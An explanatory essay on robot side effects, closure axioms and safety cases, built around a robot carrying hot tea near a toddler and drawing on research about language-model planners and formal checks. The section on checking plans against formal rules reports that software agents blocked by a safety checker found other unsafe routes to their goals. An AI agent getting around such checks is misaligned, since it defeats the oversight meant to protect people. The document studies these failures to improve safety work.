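A robot's sensors don't report open(door). They return camera pixels and joint angles, and someone normally has to decide which of these readings count as an open door. In *predicate invention*, a program makes such decisions itself and creates its own fluents. Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, describe a learned symbol as the name of a test on sensor readings. If the test is τ, the symbol stands for the set of all sensor states that pass it:

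Z = {s : τ(s) = true}

A program that learns a model might invent a symbol σ₇ that is true whenever the door is open by more than 70 degrees. An engineer reading the model then has to work out what σ₇ means. It is harder for the engineer to notice things the model has no symbol for.

Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, show how a program can lose an effect that its sensors recorded. Their robot learns skills by touching six bulbs in a row. In one version, touching bulb 1 always lights bulbs 1 and 2, and touching bulb 2 lights only bulb 2. The program builds a planning model of the first skill as follows:

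1. It trains a decision tree to distinguish states after the skill from states before it. Bulb 1 is on in every state after the skill and off in every state before it, so the tree tests only bulb 1.
2. It creates the symbol "bulb 1 is on" from this tree and records it as the skill's effect.
3. It compares the sensor readings from before and after the skill, and finds that the skill changes bulbs 1 and 2.
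4. It already has a symbol for "bulb 2 is on", from the other skill. The first skill changes bulb 2, but "bulb 2 is on" is not among the effects from step 2. The program concludes that the skill makes it false.

The finished model therefore implies that touching bulb 1 switches bulb 2 off, when in fact it always switches bulb 2 on. The decision tree was perfectly accurate at its own task, but it left out bulb 2 because bulb 1 was enough to recognise success. Step 4 then treated that omission as evidence.

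The same thing could happen to the tray robot. It needs only the tray's position to recognise that it has put the tray on the low table. If another skill has already produced a symbol for "the tea is within the toddler's reach", the program could infer that putting the tray down moves the tea *out* of reach. The engineer's formal model would then show the most dangerous step of the plan as making the toddler safer.

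Oddi and colleagues corrected the model by changing how the program summarises successful runs. For each variable that a skill changes, the program now records the range of values it takes afterwards. Bulb 2 was always on after these runs, so the effect now includes bulb 2 being on.

The new method doesn't help with facts that the robot never brings about. In another version of the experiment, the surroundings periodically switched the bulbs off, and bulb 1 would light only if bulb 2 was off. The program creates symbols only from the effects of the robot's skills, and none of those skills switched a bulb off. With either method it had no symbol for "bulb 2 is off", so it could not represent the condition for lighting bulb 1. A tray robot that learned its fluents in this way would have no symbol for the toddler being in the hall, because only the toddler and her parents change that.

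### Predictions without named facts

Some robots use a *world model*, which in its simplest form is a neural network that takes the current sensor data z and an action a and predicts the next sensor data, f(z, a). The network may well predict an image of a wet floor, but none of its outputs is labelled "wet floor", so an engineer cannot write a closure axiom about wet floors.

The missing pieces are a test τ for each fluent, a list of named actions with a definite start and end, and a description of the states Z that the claim covers. Sartor and colleagues supply the named actions as *options*, each of which has a set of states where it can start, a rule for how to move and a condition for stopping. A closure axiom for the network's predictions could then look like this:

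¬τ(z) ∧ τ(f(z, a)) → a = putdown(T), for every z in Z

If τ tests whether the tea is within reach, the axiom implies that, in the network's predictions, only putting down the tray can bring the tea within reach. A single counterexample would refute this, but trials without one can't prove it. If the change never occurs in 1,000 independent random trials of the other actions, the engineer can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. A robot that performs such actions ten times a day could still cause the change about once a month. This estimate also assumes that the network's predictions match what happens in the house and that τ recognises a cup within reach when given an image of one.

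Other systems skip prediction and turn camera pixels directly into motor commands. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider such models difficult to verify formally. They note that some recent designs separate planning from movement again, which restores a sequence of named actions that people can inspect.

Their own system gets its named facts from a *vision-language model*, a neural network that answers questions about images. It first lists the objects in the room, then checks a cropped picture of each for properties such as "hot" or "made of metal", and finally describes how the objects are arranged. An engineer can state closure axioms about these facts, but any of the facts may be wrong, since a photograph of a mug, for example, often doesn't show whether the tea in it is hot.

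A predictive network may be more useful for finding gaps in a logical model than for proving that it has none. An engineer could run the tray plan through the network and notice a dark patch on the hall floor in the predicted images. The engineer would then add wet(floor) to the logical model and check in the house whether the robot spills tea.

### Incomplete goals and richer vocabularies

Learned models also change what people know when they give a robot a goal. Klassen and colleagues argued in 2022 that someone who builds a model by hand has to think about its fluents and will probably remember them when writing the goal, whereas someone who receives a learned model may never have examined it. They describe six ways a goal can end up incomplete.

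| Why the goal is incomplete | How this could happen with the tray |
|---|---|
| The person doesn't realise that the effect is possible | nobody thinks about the cup on the tray |
| The person misunderstands a learned fluent | "low table" covers tables up to 30 centimetres, and the hall table is 45 |
| The person doesn't know that a fluent exists | reach(C) is one of 5,000 fluents in the model |
| The model has no fluent for the effect | nothing represents the temperature of the tea |
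| The model wrongly implies that the effect can't happen | the learned effects of walking don't include spills |
| The person expects common sense | a parent asks for the tray and assumes the robot will keep hot tea away from a toddler |

Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in general-purpose learned models, which could have a very large vocabulary, including fluents that nobody needed for the current task. If one of these fluents represents whether a vase is broken, a planner can detect that its plan breaks the vase even when the goal doesn't mention vases. It could then look for a plan that changes fewer facts or disrupts fewer people.

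This depends on the learning program keeping such facts, and the bulb experiment gives reason to doubt that it would. Klassen and colleagues recognise the difficulty and call for programs that learn more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires. Their own planning experiments used hand-written models that included the relevant fluents, so they don't show how rich a learned vocabulary would be.

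An older method for handling effects that the model can't represent at all is to have the planner offer several quite different plans and let the user pick one. Because the tea is hot, a parent might choose the plan that leaves the cup in the kitchen, even though the model contains nothing about temperature. This takes more of the parent's time and works only if the parent thinks of the danger when comparing the plans.

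### Plans written by language models

A language model might supply the missing common sense, since it has learned from many descriptions of children and hot drinks. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* with DESPITE, a collection of 12,279 planning tasks. In one example, a person tells the robot to put down a knife and adds that a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table or in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach.

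DESPITE represents danger as a conditional effect on a counter d, which starts at 0. Some actions have a danger condition c(a) and an increment δ(a):

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ(a) if c(a) is true just before step i; otherwise dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁

Putting the knife on the table increases the danger counter d if child_near(table) is true. A plan is safe if it achieves the goal and d is still 0 at the end. The language model receives the goal, the actions and the fact that a child is near the table, but not the counter or the danger conditions, so it has to infer the danger. An ordinary program then checks the plan and always returns the same result for the same plan.

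The main experiment compared 23 language models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Five models found a valid plan for more than 90% of the tasks.

| Language model | Tasks with a valid plan | Share of valid plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp (thinking) | 99.3% | 56.7% |
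| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, but about 28.3% of its plans were valid and dangerous. The paper also gives a figure of 28.7%, which matches the share of tasks without a safe, valid plan. That share includes the 0.4% of tasks for which the model found no valid plan.

To separate planning ability from awareness of danger, Zhang, Qu and colleagues also checked whether each plan would avoid danger if all its steps were possible. Across 18 open models, the share of plans that passed this check ranged only from 38% to 57%, though the largest model was about 200 times the size of the smallest. The share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans were valid.

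The language models were particularly weak at avoiding harm to nearby objects and the surroundings. When the danger was to something other than a person or the robot, such as an object next to the one the robot was moving, at least one of seven models produced an unsafe plan in 74.1% of tasks, compared with 65.2% when a person was at risk. Adding irrelevant actions to 50 task descriptions reduced the share of safe plans by 18.6 percentage points on average, and a robot in a real house has many irrelevant actions available to it.

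These percentages don't measure accident rates. Zhang, Qu and colleagues chose the 1,044 tasks because other language models had found them difficult, and another language model wrote the tasks before people reviewed them. They tested the commercial models in November 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones. Still, the results show that a plan's validity is poor evidence of its safety, even when the task description contains the facts needed to infer the danger.

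The counter can also miss dangers because it includes only those that somebody encoded, so d = 0 doesn't mean that nothing else went wrong. Because the method allows actions that reduce d, such as mopping up a spill, a plan could put a child in danger halfway through and still finish with d = 0. An engineer should therefore check the counter after every step.

### Checking a language model's plan against formal rules

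An engineer can have a logic program check each plan before the robot moves, instead of trusting the language model's judgment. Wu, Zheng and colleagues built such a system for household robots. A language model drafts each of the program's rules from safety documents and cites the sentences it is based on, then a human expert accepts, corrects or rejects the rule. This process produced 92 rules in two days.

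The logic program classifies each plan as safe, unsafe or unknown. If a plan is unsafe, the planner receives the reason, such as a metal pot in the microwave that could cause sparks, and writes a new plan. If a necessary fact is unknown, the system asks the user. On a set of home safety tasks, the system produced no hazardous actions and had a goal-condition rate of 77.3%, the highest of the methods compared. It needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction.

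The result depends on the facts that the vision-language model supplies. If the model omits the tea's temperature and a rule requires it, the verdict is "unknown" and the system asks the parent a question. If the model labels hot tea as cold, the logic program may correctly deduce from that false premise that the plan is safe.

Blocking individual actions may not make the whole task safe either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in systems that act on a language model's decisions. In one study, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions by software agents that carry out transactions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A tray robot barred from using the low table might likewise put the tea on a chair.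 Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low because each rests on only one or two studies.

### When a wrong translation passes

A formal check needs a formal requirement, but people usually give instructions in ordinary language. If a language model translates the instruction into PDDL, its mistakes become part of the requirement the checker uses. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning. Zhang, Qu and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, in which a planning program could read 96.1% of the translations and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. Most of the wrong translations could therefore be solved without producing an error.

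Some systems use the planner's error messages to improve the translation. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the objects, initial facts and goal, then revises them if the planner finds no plan. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, additional training raised the share of readable translations that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the revisions raised it to 80.7%.

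The revisions stop when the planner succeeds or the program runs out of attempts. Revision works for errors that make the task impossible. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the translation omits a road between two places, so a truck can't deliver its package, and the planner's failure points to the missing road. An error that makes the task easier, such as leaving out a safety requirement, doesn't trigger a revision.

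Suppose a parent says, "Bring the tray to the hall, but don't let my daughter get the tea." The language model translates the second half as "the toddler never holds the cup":

¬has(toddler, C), in every state

The check then goes as follows:

1. The planning program accepts the formula, because it is well formed.
2. The planner returns the original five-step plan, which ends with the tray on the low table.
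3. A plan validator checks the plan. The model contains only the robot's actions, and none of them puts the cup in the toddler's hands, so has(toddler, C) is always false.
4. The validator reports that the plan meets the requirement, and the robot puts hot tea within the toddler's reach.

Every program after the translation worked correctly. But no plan in this model could have violated the mistranslated requirement, so the check would have approved a plan to leave the tea on the floor beside her. With the correct translation, ¬reach(C), the plan would have failed the check at step 5.

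An engineer can catch this mistake by running the check on a plan known to be dangerous. The original tray plan should fail, and if it passes, either the translation or the model is wrong. Each task in DESPITE comes with a safe plan and an unsafe one, so these tasks suit this kind of test. The engineer can also use a planner to search for a plan that violates the requirement. If it finds none, either the robot can't cause the harm or the model can't represent it, and someone has to find out which.

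The test needs several dangerous plans that cause the same harm in different ways, because a wrong translation can still reject one of them. If the language model had written "the tray is never on the low table", that rule would correctly reject the original plan but accept a plan that puts the tray on a chair.

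## Using the list in a safety case

The engineer who computed a list of side effects may be satisfied with it, but a safety case has to satisfy someone else, the *assessor*, who looks for reasons why the plan might still be unsafe. The assessor may be a regulator, a customer's engineer or a colleague from another team.

A safety case usually has five kinds of part. A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the tea stays out of the toddler's reach". *Evidence* is something an assessor can examine, such as a test report, a measurement or a proof. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a claim. The *context* is the particular robot, rooms and people the claims are about. An *assumption* is a statement the argument depends on and the engineer asks the assessor to accept.

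Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, explain that a robot on a UK nuclear site needs a complete trail of claims, arguments and evidence. They warn that an analysis of a robot's behaviour is not enough if it ignores the specific task and location. Likewise, a proof that the tray robot changes nothing else is of little use to an assessor without a description of the house.

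### An argument for the tray robot

No safety case could succeed for the original tray plan, because it leaves hot tea within a toddler's reach. The argument here is for the repaired plan, in which the cup stays in the kitchen:

1. Open the door.
2. Pick up C.
3. Put C on the kitchen counter.
4. Pick up T.
5. Walk to the doorway.
6. Walk to the hall.
7. Put T on the low table.

The robot leaves the door open at the end because closing it could trap the toddler's fingers.

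The top claim is that carrying out this plan causes no unacceptable harm in this home. The context lists the robot's hardware and software versions, the two rooms, and the people in the house: a parent and a toddler who can't open doors or climb. Five sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | What a proof can contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: the model has a fluent for every change that could cause harm here | nothing | hazard analysis, a walk through the house, trial runs |
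| Axioms: the effect and closure axioms are true of this robot and house | that the axioms do not contradict each other | tests of effects, measurements, inspection of the house and the robot's code |
| Computation: the list contains every change that follows from the axioms and the starting facts | nearly everything | a check that the input files describe this plan |
| Judgement: every change on the list is acceptable | that the plan satisfies a stated constraint, such as dont-disturb(¬reach(C)) | people's agreement that these are the right constraints |
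| Execution: the robot performs these seven steps and nothing else | that parts of the code meet their specification | trial runs, tests with deliberate faults, monitoring, records from use |

To see why the top claim needs all five, suppose that the plan causes an unacceptable harm. Some change must have led to it.

1. By the vocabulary sub-claim, the model has a fluent for that change.
2. The robot performed the planned steps and the axioms are true, so the change follows from the model.
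3. By the computation sub-claim, the change is on the list.
4. By the judgement sub-claim, it is acceptable, which contradicts the supposition.

In step 3, the engineer has to count an undecided entry as a change. Otherwise the harm could come from a change that the engineer could neither prove nor rule out.

A proof of the computation strengthens this argument only modestly. Suppose the assessor gives each of the five sub-claims a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false could then be as high as 25%. A flawless proof of the computation lowers this bound to 20%. A second proof wouldn't lower it any further, so the engineer would do better to spend that time examining the house.

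The judgement sub-claim needs some scale of harm. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) uses a grid adapted from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems. The grid combines how often a hazard could occur, from "incredible" to "frequent", with how bad the consequences would be, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Each combination falls into one of four classes, and the designer must reduce any risk in the two worst. A logical list helps with the consequences but gives almost no information about frequency, because the axioms imply only that something can happen. Woodman and colleagues assigned their classes by judgement and experience, and they acknowledge that frequencies get rapidly harder to estimate as the robot's surroundings become more complex.

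For the execution sub-claim, Woodman and colleagues propose a separate safety layer that stops the control software from performing unsafe operations. Engineers write its rules during the hazard analysis, so they can also use the layer to test whether the robot meets the safety requirements. The researchers introduced faults into the sensors and controllers of a simulated robot that moved objects around, and they report that the layer handled controller faults consistently. For the tray, such a layer could stop the robot from lowering anything hot onto the low table, but only if someone had thought of that rule.

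### Closure axioms an assessor can challenge

Few assessors can read the situation calculus, and those who can may not know the house. The engineer should therefore restate each closure axiom as a plain sentence and pair it with a question whose answer could show it to be false. Each row of the following table combines a fluent's two closure axioms.

| Assumption | A question that could refute it | How to find out |
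|---|---|---|
| The door opens or closes only if the robot opens or closes it | Does a draught move it? | leave it ajar with the windows open |
| The robot takes hold of or lets go of an object only when picking up or putting down | Does the gripper open if the robot stumbles or loses power? | search the code, cut the power |
| An object comes to rest on another, or leaves it, only if the robot puts it down or picks it up | Can the tray slide off the table? | tilt and push a loaded tray |
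| T and C change location only if the robot carries them | Who else might pick them up? | ask the family |
| C comes within the toddler's reach, or leaves it, only if the robot moves C | Can the toddler move closer to C? | watch where she can go |
| The doorway becomes blocked or clear only if the robot or an object it handles enters or leaves it | Could someone leave a pushchair there? | ask the family |

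The fourth assumption covers only the tray and the cup, so it no longer implies that the toddler stays where she is.

Suppose the assessor challenges the fifth assumption. Half of it, in logical notation, is:

¬reach(C, s) ∧ reach(C, do(a, s)) → moves(a, C, s)

The tea comes within the toddler's reach only if action a moves the cup. The assessor objects that the robot opens the door in step 1 and leaves it open, so the toddler can walk into the kitchen.

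The objection is correct. The engineer had counted an object as within her reach if she could touch it from somewhere she can stand in the hall. That was adequate while the door was closed. But the kitchen counter is 90 centimetres high and she can reach up to 1 metre, so opening the door can bring a cup near the edge within her reach even if the cup doesn't move. The analysis of the original plan had the same flaw, but nobody noticed because the tea ended up within reach anyway.

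The engineer corrects the axiom:

¬reach(C, s) ∧ reach(C, do(a, s)) → moves(a, C, s) ∨ (a = open-door ∧ ¬high(C, s))

The new fluent high(C) means that the cup is more than 1 metre above the floor. With this axiom, the engineer can no longer prove that step 1 is safe, so the engineer changes the plan. The robot now puts the cup on a kitchen shelf 1.4 metres above the floor before it opens the door. The toddler is behind the closed door while the robot moves the cup. The cup is already high when the door opens, and no later step moves it, so the tea stays out of her reach. The new evidence is a measurement of the shelf and one of the toddler.

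The challenge also reveals a weakness in the judgement sub-claim. An open door and a cup on the counter each seemed harmless, so someone judging one entry at a time would have accepted both. The sub-claim should therefore cover combinations of changes. A list of ten side effects has 45 pairs, which two people could go through in an afternoon.

Some assumptions depend on a person's cooperation, such as the assumption that the parent won't take the cup off the shelf while the robot carries out the plan. For each of these, a safety case should name the person and include a record that they agreed, because an assessor may otherwise find that the parent was never told.

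### "Nothing else changes" in software specifications

Programmers face the frame problem too. They often specify a procedure by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. A procedure could meet the specification "the robot's speed is now 0.2 metres per second" and still open the gripper, because the specification doesn't mention the gripper.

In *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995), Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter showed that specifications become long and hard to revise if their writers have to list everything that stays the same. The difficulty is especially severe in object-oriented programs, where one part of a program can inherit procedures from another. Their solution was to borrow explanation closure from AI. For each variable, the specification states which procedures may change it, and under what conditions. For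 a robot's gripper, such a statement might be:

gripper′ ≠ gripper → procedure = grasp ∨ procedure = release

Here gripper is the variable's value before the procedure runs and gripper′ is its value afterwards. A programmer who adds a new procedure doesn't have to state that it leaves the gripper unchanged, because this already follows.

Borgida and his co-authors argued that writing these axioms also reminds people of effects they forgot to specify. They offered an algorithm that generates the axioms from the rest of the specification, but an engineer who relies on it loses much of that benefit.

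Their paper is about software in general, and using it for a robot's gripper is a proposal. The proposal is promising because it is easier to check that a list of causes is complete for a program than for a house. A tool can often find every line of code that changes a variable, whereas nobody can list everything that might close a door. If the tool finds that the walking software also opens the gripper when the robot stumbles, the engineer knows that the closure axiom for holding(x) is false without waiting for the robot to drop something.

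This check covers only the variable, so it can miss a tray slipping out of a gripper that the software records as closed. The motor's own electronics may also move the gripper without changing the variable. If a neural network computes all the motor commands, the tool may find only the line that sends them, so the engineer learns nothing about when the gripper opens.

### What published robot safety work contains

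No published robot safety case appears to use explanation closure by name, so presenting closure axioms as assumptions is a proposal. The other parts of the tray argument have closer precedents.

Anderson and Dennis built a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond, where spent fuel lies under more than ten metres of water. Their top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. They support it with a comparison with other ways of doing the job, an analysis of the hazards, the safety requirements that follow from it, evidence that the design meets those requirements, and compliance with standards and good practice. The tray argument lacks the comparison, since nobody has had to explain why the parent can't carry the tray. UK nuclear sites must also reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, which is more demanding than causing no unacceptable harm. Under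 that requirement, an assessor could ask why the family doesn't let the tea cool first, if they could easily do so.

Their example focuses on one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents, and two ways of controlling it. The first is a ring of whiskers around the robot that trip a switch when they touch something, cutting power to the propellers. This is crude, because the robot can't steer around the obstacle, but it is simple enough to support a strong claim about its reliability. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a safety case could use it now.

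The second way lets the robot take evasive action. An image classifier or an independent collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, can trigger a program that uses explicit rules to choose what to do. A model checker can run the actual program and search for a situation in which the rules fail to avoid a collision. Anderson and Dennis know of no such tool that also checks timing, so they suggest a timer that stops the robot if it reacts too slowly. They consider this approach feasible in the medium term, but the existing software is academic and depends on Java, which they regard as a poor substitute for a language designed for safety-critical systems.

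They argue that the simplest effective protection is always preferable, which is a serious objection to relying on an elaborate logical argument in the tea example. A lid that a toddler can't open protects her even if the closure axiom for reach(C) is false, and an assessor can test the lid in a minute. A list of effects still helps identify which protections the robot needs. The whiskers, for instance, don't protect against propeller splash or a hydrogen explosion at the surface, two of the hazards that Anderson and Dennis name but leave out of their example.

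The online version of the case states its assumptions. Autonomy and Verification's *Other O1.1 Assumptions* lists ten, including that the robot is hypothetical and that the case is incomplete. The case covers only risks from the robot's physical presence and movement, so it excludes harm from misreading the survey data. Another assumption is that the hazards in the environment are known. This serves the same purpose as a completeness assumption, but it is so broad that an assessor can hardly test it. "Only the robot can move the door" is a better assumption for a safety case because it is much easier to refute.

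*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022), from the University of York, proposes *decision safety analysis*. Analysts find each point where the robot must choose, list the options, and combine each option with what is true and what the robot believes. They work out which combinations are hazardous and write safety requirements to prevent them.

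One example is a robot that delivers packages in a university building. Where there may be a blind corner, the robot can continue, slow down, take another route or stop. Combining these four actions with whether the corner exists and whether the robot believes it does gives 16 cases. Continuing at full speed around an unnoticed corner is hazardous, but stopping suddenly for a corner that isn't there may also be unsafe. One resulting requirement is that the robot slow to 0.25 metres per second near blind corners.

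The same method reveals a gap in the tray proof. Suppose the cup slips from the gripper when the robot tries to move it to the shelf, and stays on the tray. In the hall, the robot has to decide whether to put the tray down.

| Cup on the tray? | Robot's belief | Puts the tray on the low table | Keeps holding the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | hazardous, because of a bad decision | safe, but the delivery is unfinished |
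| yes | no | hazardous, because of a false belief | safe by luck |
| no | yes | safe by luck | safe but unnecessary |
| no | no | correct | safe but unnecessary |

The proof covers only the last row. It implies that the cup is not on the tray, and the model has no separate fluent for what the robot believes. To deal with the second row, the engineer could require the robot to check the tray with its camera and weigh it before leaving the kitchen.

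For the delivery robot, Osborne and colleagues obtained 32 safety requirements, three of which applied to the building's control system. Their full HAZOP-style analysis, which ran to 834 lines, added no further requirements for the robots. They tried the method on only one robot system and don't claim that it would work as well elsewhere. The method also depends on a complete description of the robot's surroundings, and they warn that analysts could miss critical interactions if the description lacks something important. Their paper doesn't cover how to show that the description is complete, so decision safety analysis leaves the vocabulary sub-claim without support.

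York has also published broader guidance, SACE, on building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments. One stage covers what happens when a system leaves the conditions its designers planned for. For the tray robot, this could happen when a visitor brings a toddler who can climb.

Anas Shrinah and Kerstin Eder have worked on verifying *planning domain models*, which describe the actions a planner can use to build its plans. They point out that many of the unsafe action sequences a model checker finds in such a model may be false alarms, because no sound planner would produce them. For example, the model checker might find that the robot could carry the tea to the toddler and stay there forever, without delivering the tray. They therefore restrict the search to sequences that a planner could return for an actual goal. This saves assessors from investigating irrelevant failures,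 but a real robot can break down halfway through a plan, so the engineer should check unfinished plans separately.

### What standards and the law require

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, the designer first sets the machine's limits, such as its intended use and the space it needs, then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them where necessary. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies this approach to industrial robots. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and the final draft of its successor extends to service robots in general. These standards address hazards, and none requires a list of everything that a plan changes or a proof that nothing else changes. Manufacturers may use the standards to show that they comply with a law, but the standards have no legal application date of their own.

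The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets health and safety requirements for machinery, similarly requires manufacturers to identify the hazards a machine can create, but not to list harmless changes. The best reason to compute a full list of effects anyway is that a hazard can look harmless, as an open door does until someone realises that a toddler can walk through it to a cup of tea.

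Some of the regulation's requirements do resemble closure axioms. For example, a machine may start only when someone deliberately uses a control provided for that purpose:

¬running(s) ∧ running(do(a, s)) → a = use-start-control

Machines in automatic mode are an exception and may start without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. Once a part has stopped, only use of the controls may move it out of position, unless the movement is harmless. If the power or network connection fails, nothing the machine is holding may fall, so a power cut must not be a possible explanation for the tray robot letting go of the tray. The regulation obliges the manufacturer to build a robot for which the engineer's description, the closure axiom, is true.

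The regulation also requires precautions against falling objects and injury from hot parts or materials. It is less clear whether the rule on hot materials covers a cup of tea that the robot has put down and left.

A robot for private homes may be outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. The regulation might therefore cover a tray robot in a restaurant but not the same robot in a family's hall.

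The machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Northern Ireland Assembly notes that it replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on that date. Countries may not block the sale of machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before then. The regulation was originally due to apply from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI systems to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover high-risk AI systems that are safety components of a machine or are themselves machinery products. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, but not if it is only for convenience or automation. A program that checks plans for danger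 would probably qualify as a safety component, but the planner that decides where to put the hot tea might not, even though it is more likely to cause a scald.

### Questions for the engineer, and when to ask them again

An assessor of the tray argument should start with the entries marked "unchanged", because a false one is so easy to miss. Useful questions include:

- Which closure axiom does each of these entries depend on, and who besides its writer has tried to refute it?
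- Did a program generate the closure axioms from the effect axioms?
- Who resolved the undecided entries, and with what measurements?
- Does the check reject several plans that everyone knows to be dangerous?
- What happens if the robot stops after any given step?
- Would a simpler protection, such as a lid, make part of the argument unnecessary?

Anderson and Dennis describe a requirement for independent checks of a nuclear robot's finished software and its tests, in addition to evidence of good development practice. The tray's closure axioms should also be checked independently, because someone who forgot to include the open door is unlikely to notice the omission on rereading.

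The answers apply only to the robot, house and model that the assessor examined. The next table gives examples of changes that should prompt a review of the safety argument.

| Change | Sub-claim in doubt | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| New software lets the robot walk and put things down at the same time | axioms, execution | revise the closure axioms for holding(x), search the code, repeat the trial runs |
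| A new vision system recognises cups | execution | test it on the family's cups, including full ones |
| The family replaces the kitchen shelf | axioms | measure the new shelf and recompute the list |
| The family gets a dog | vocabulary, axioms | repeat the hazard analysis and revise the assumptions about who can move things |
| An engineer adds a fluent for spilled tea | axioms, computation | write its closure axioms and recompute the list |
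| The robot makes forty deliveries an hour instead of one | judgement | reconsider temporary changes, such as the blocked doorway |

The machinery regulation sets a much higher threshold. It defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A software update that the manufacturer planned does not count. Bringing a dog into the house does not count either, because it doesn't change the robot.

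Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. The shelf is 40 centimetres higher than the toddler can reach, but a kitchen chair is about 45 centimetres high, so the argument fails once she learns to climb onto one. The safety case should state who is watching for this and what the robot must stop doing when it happens.
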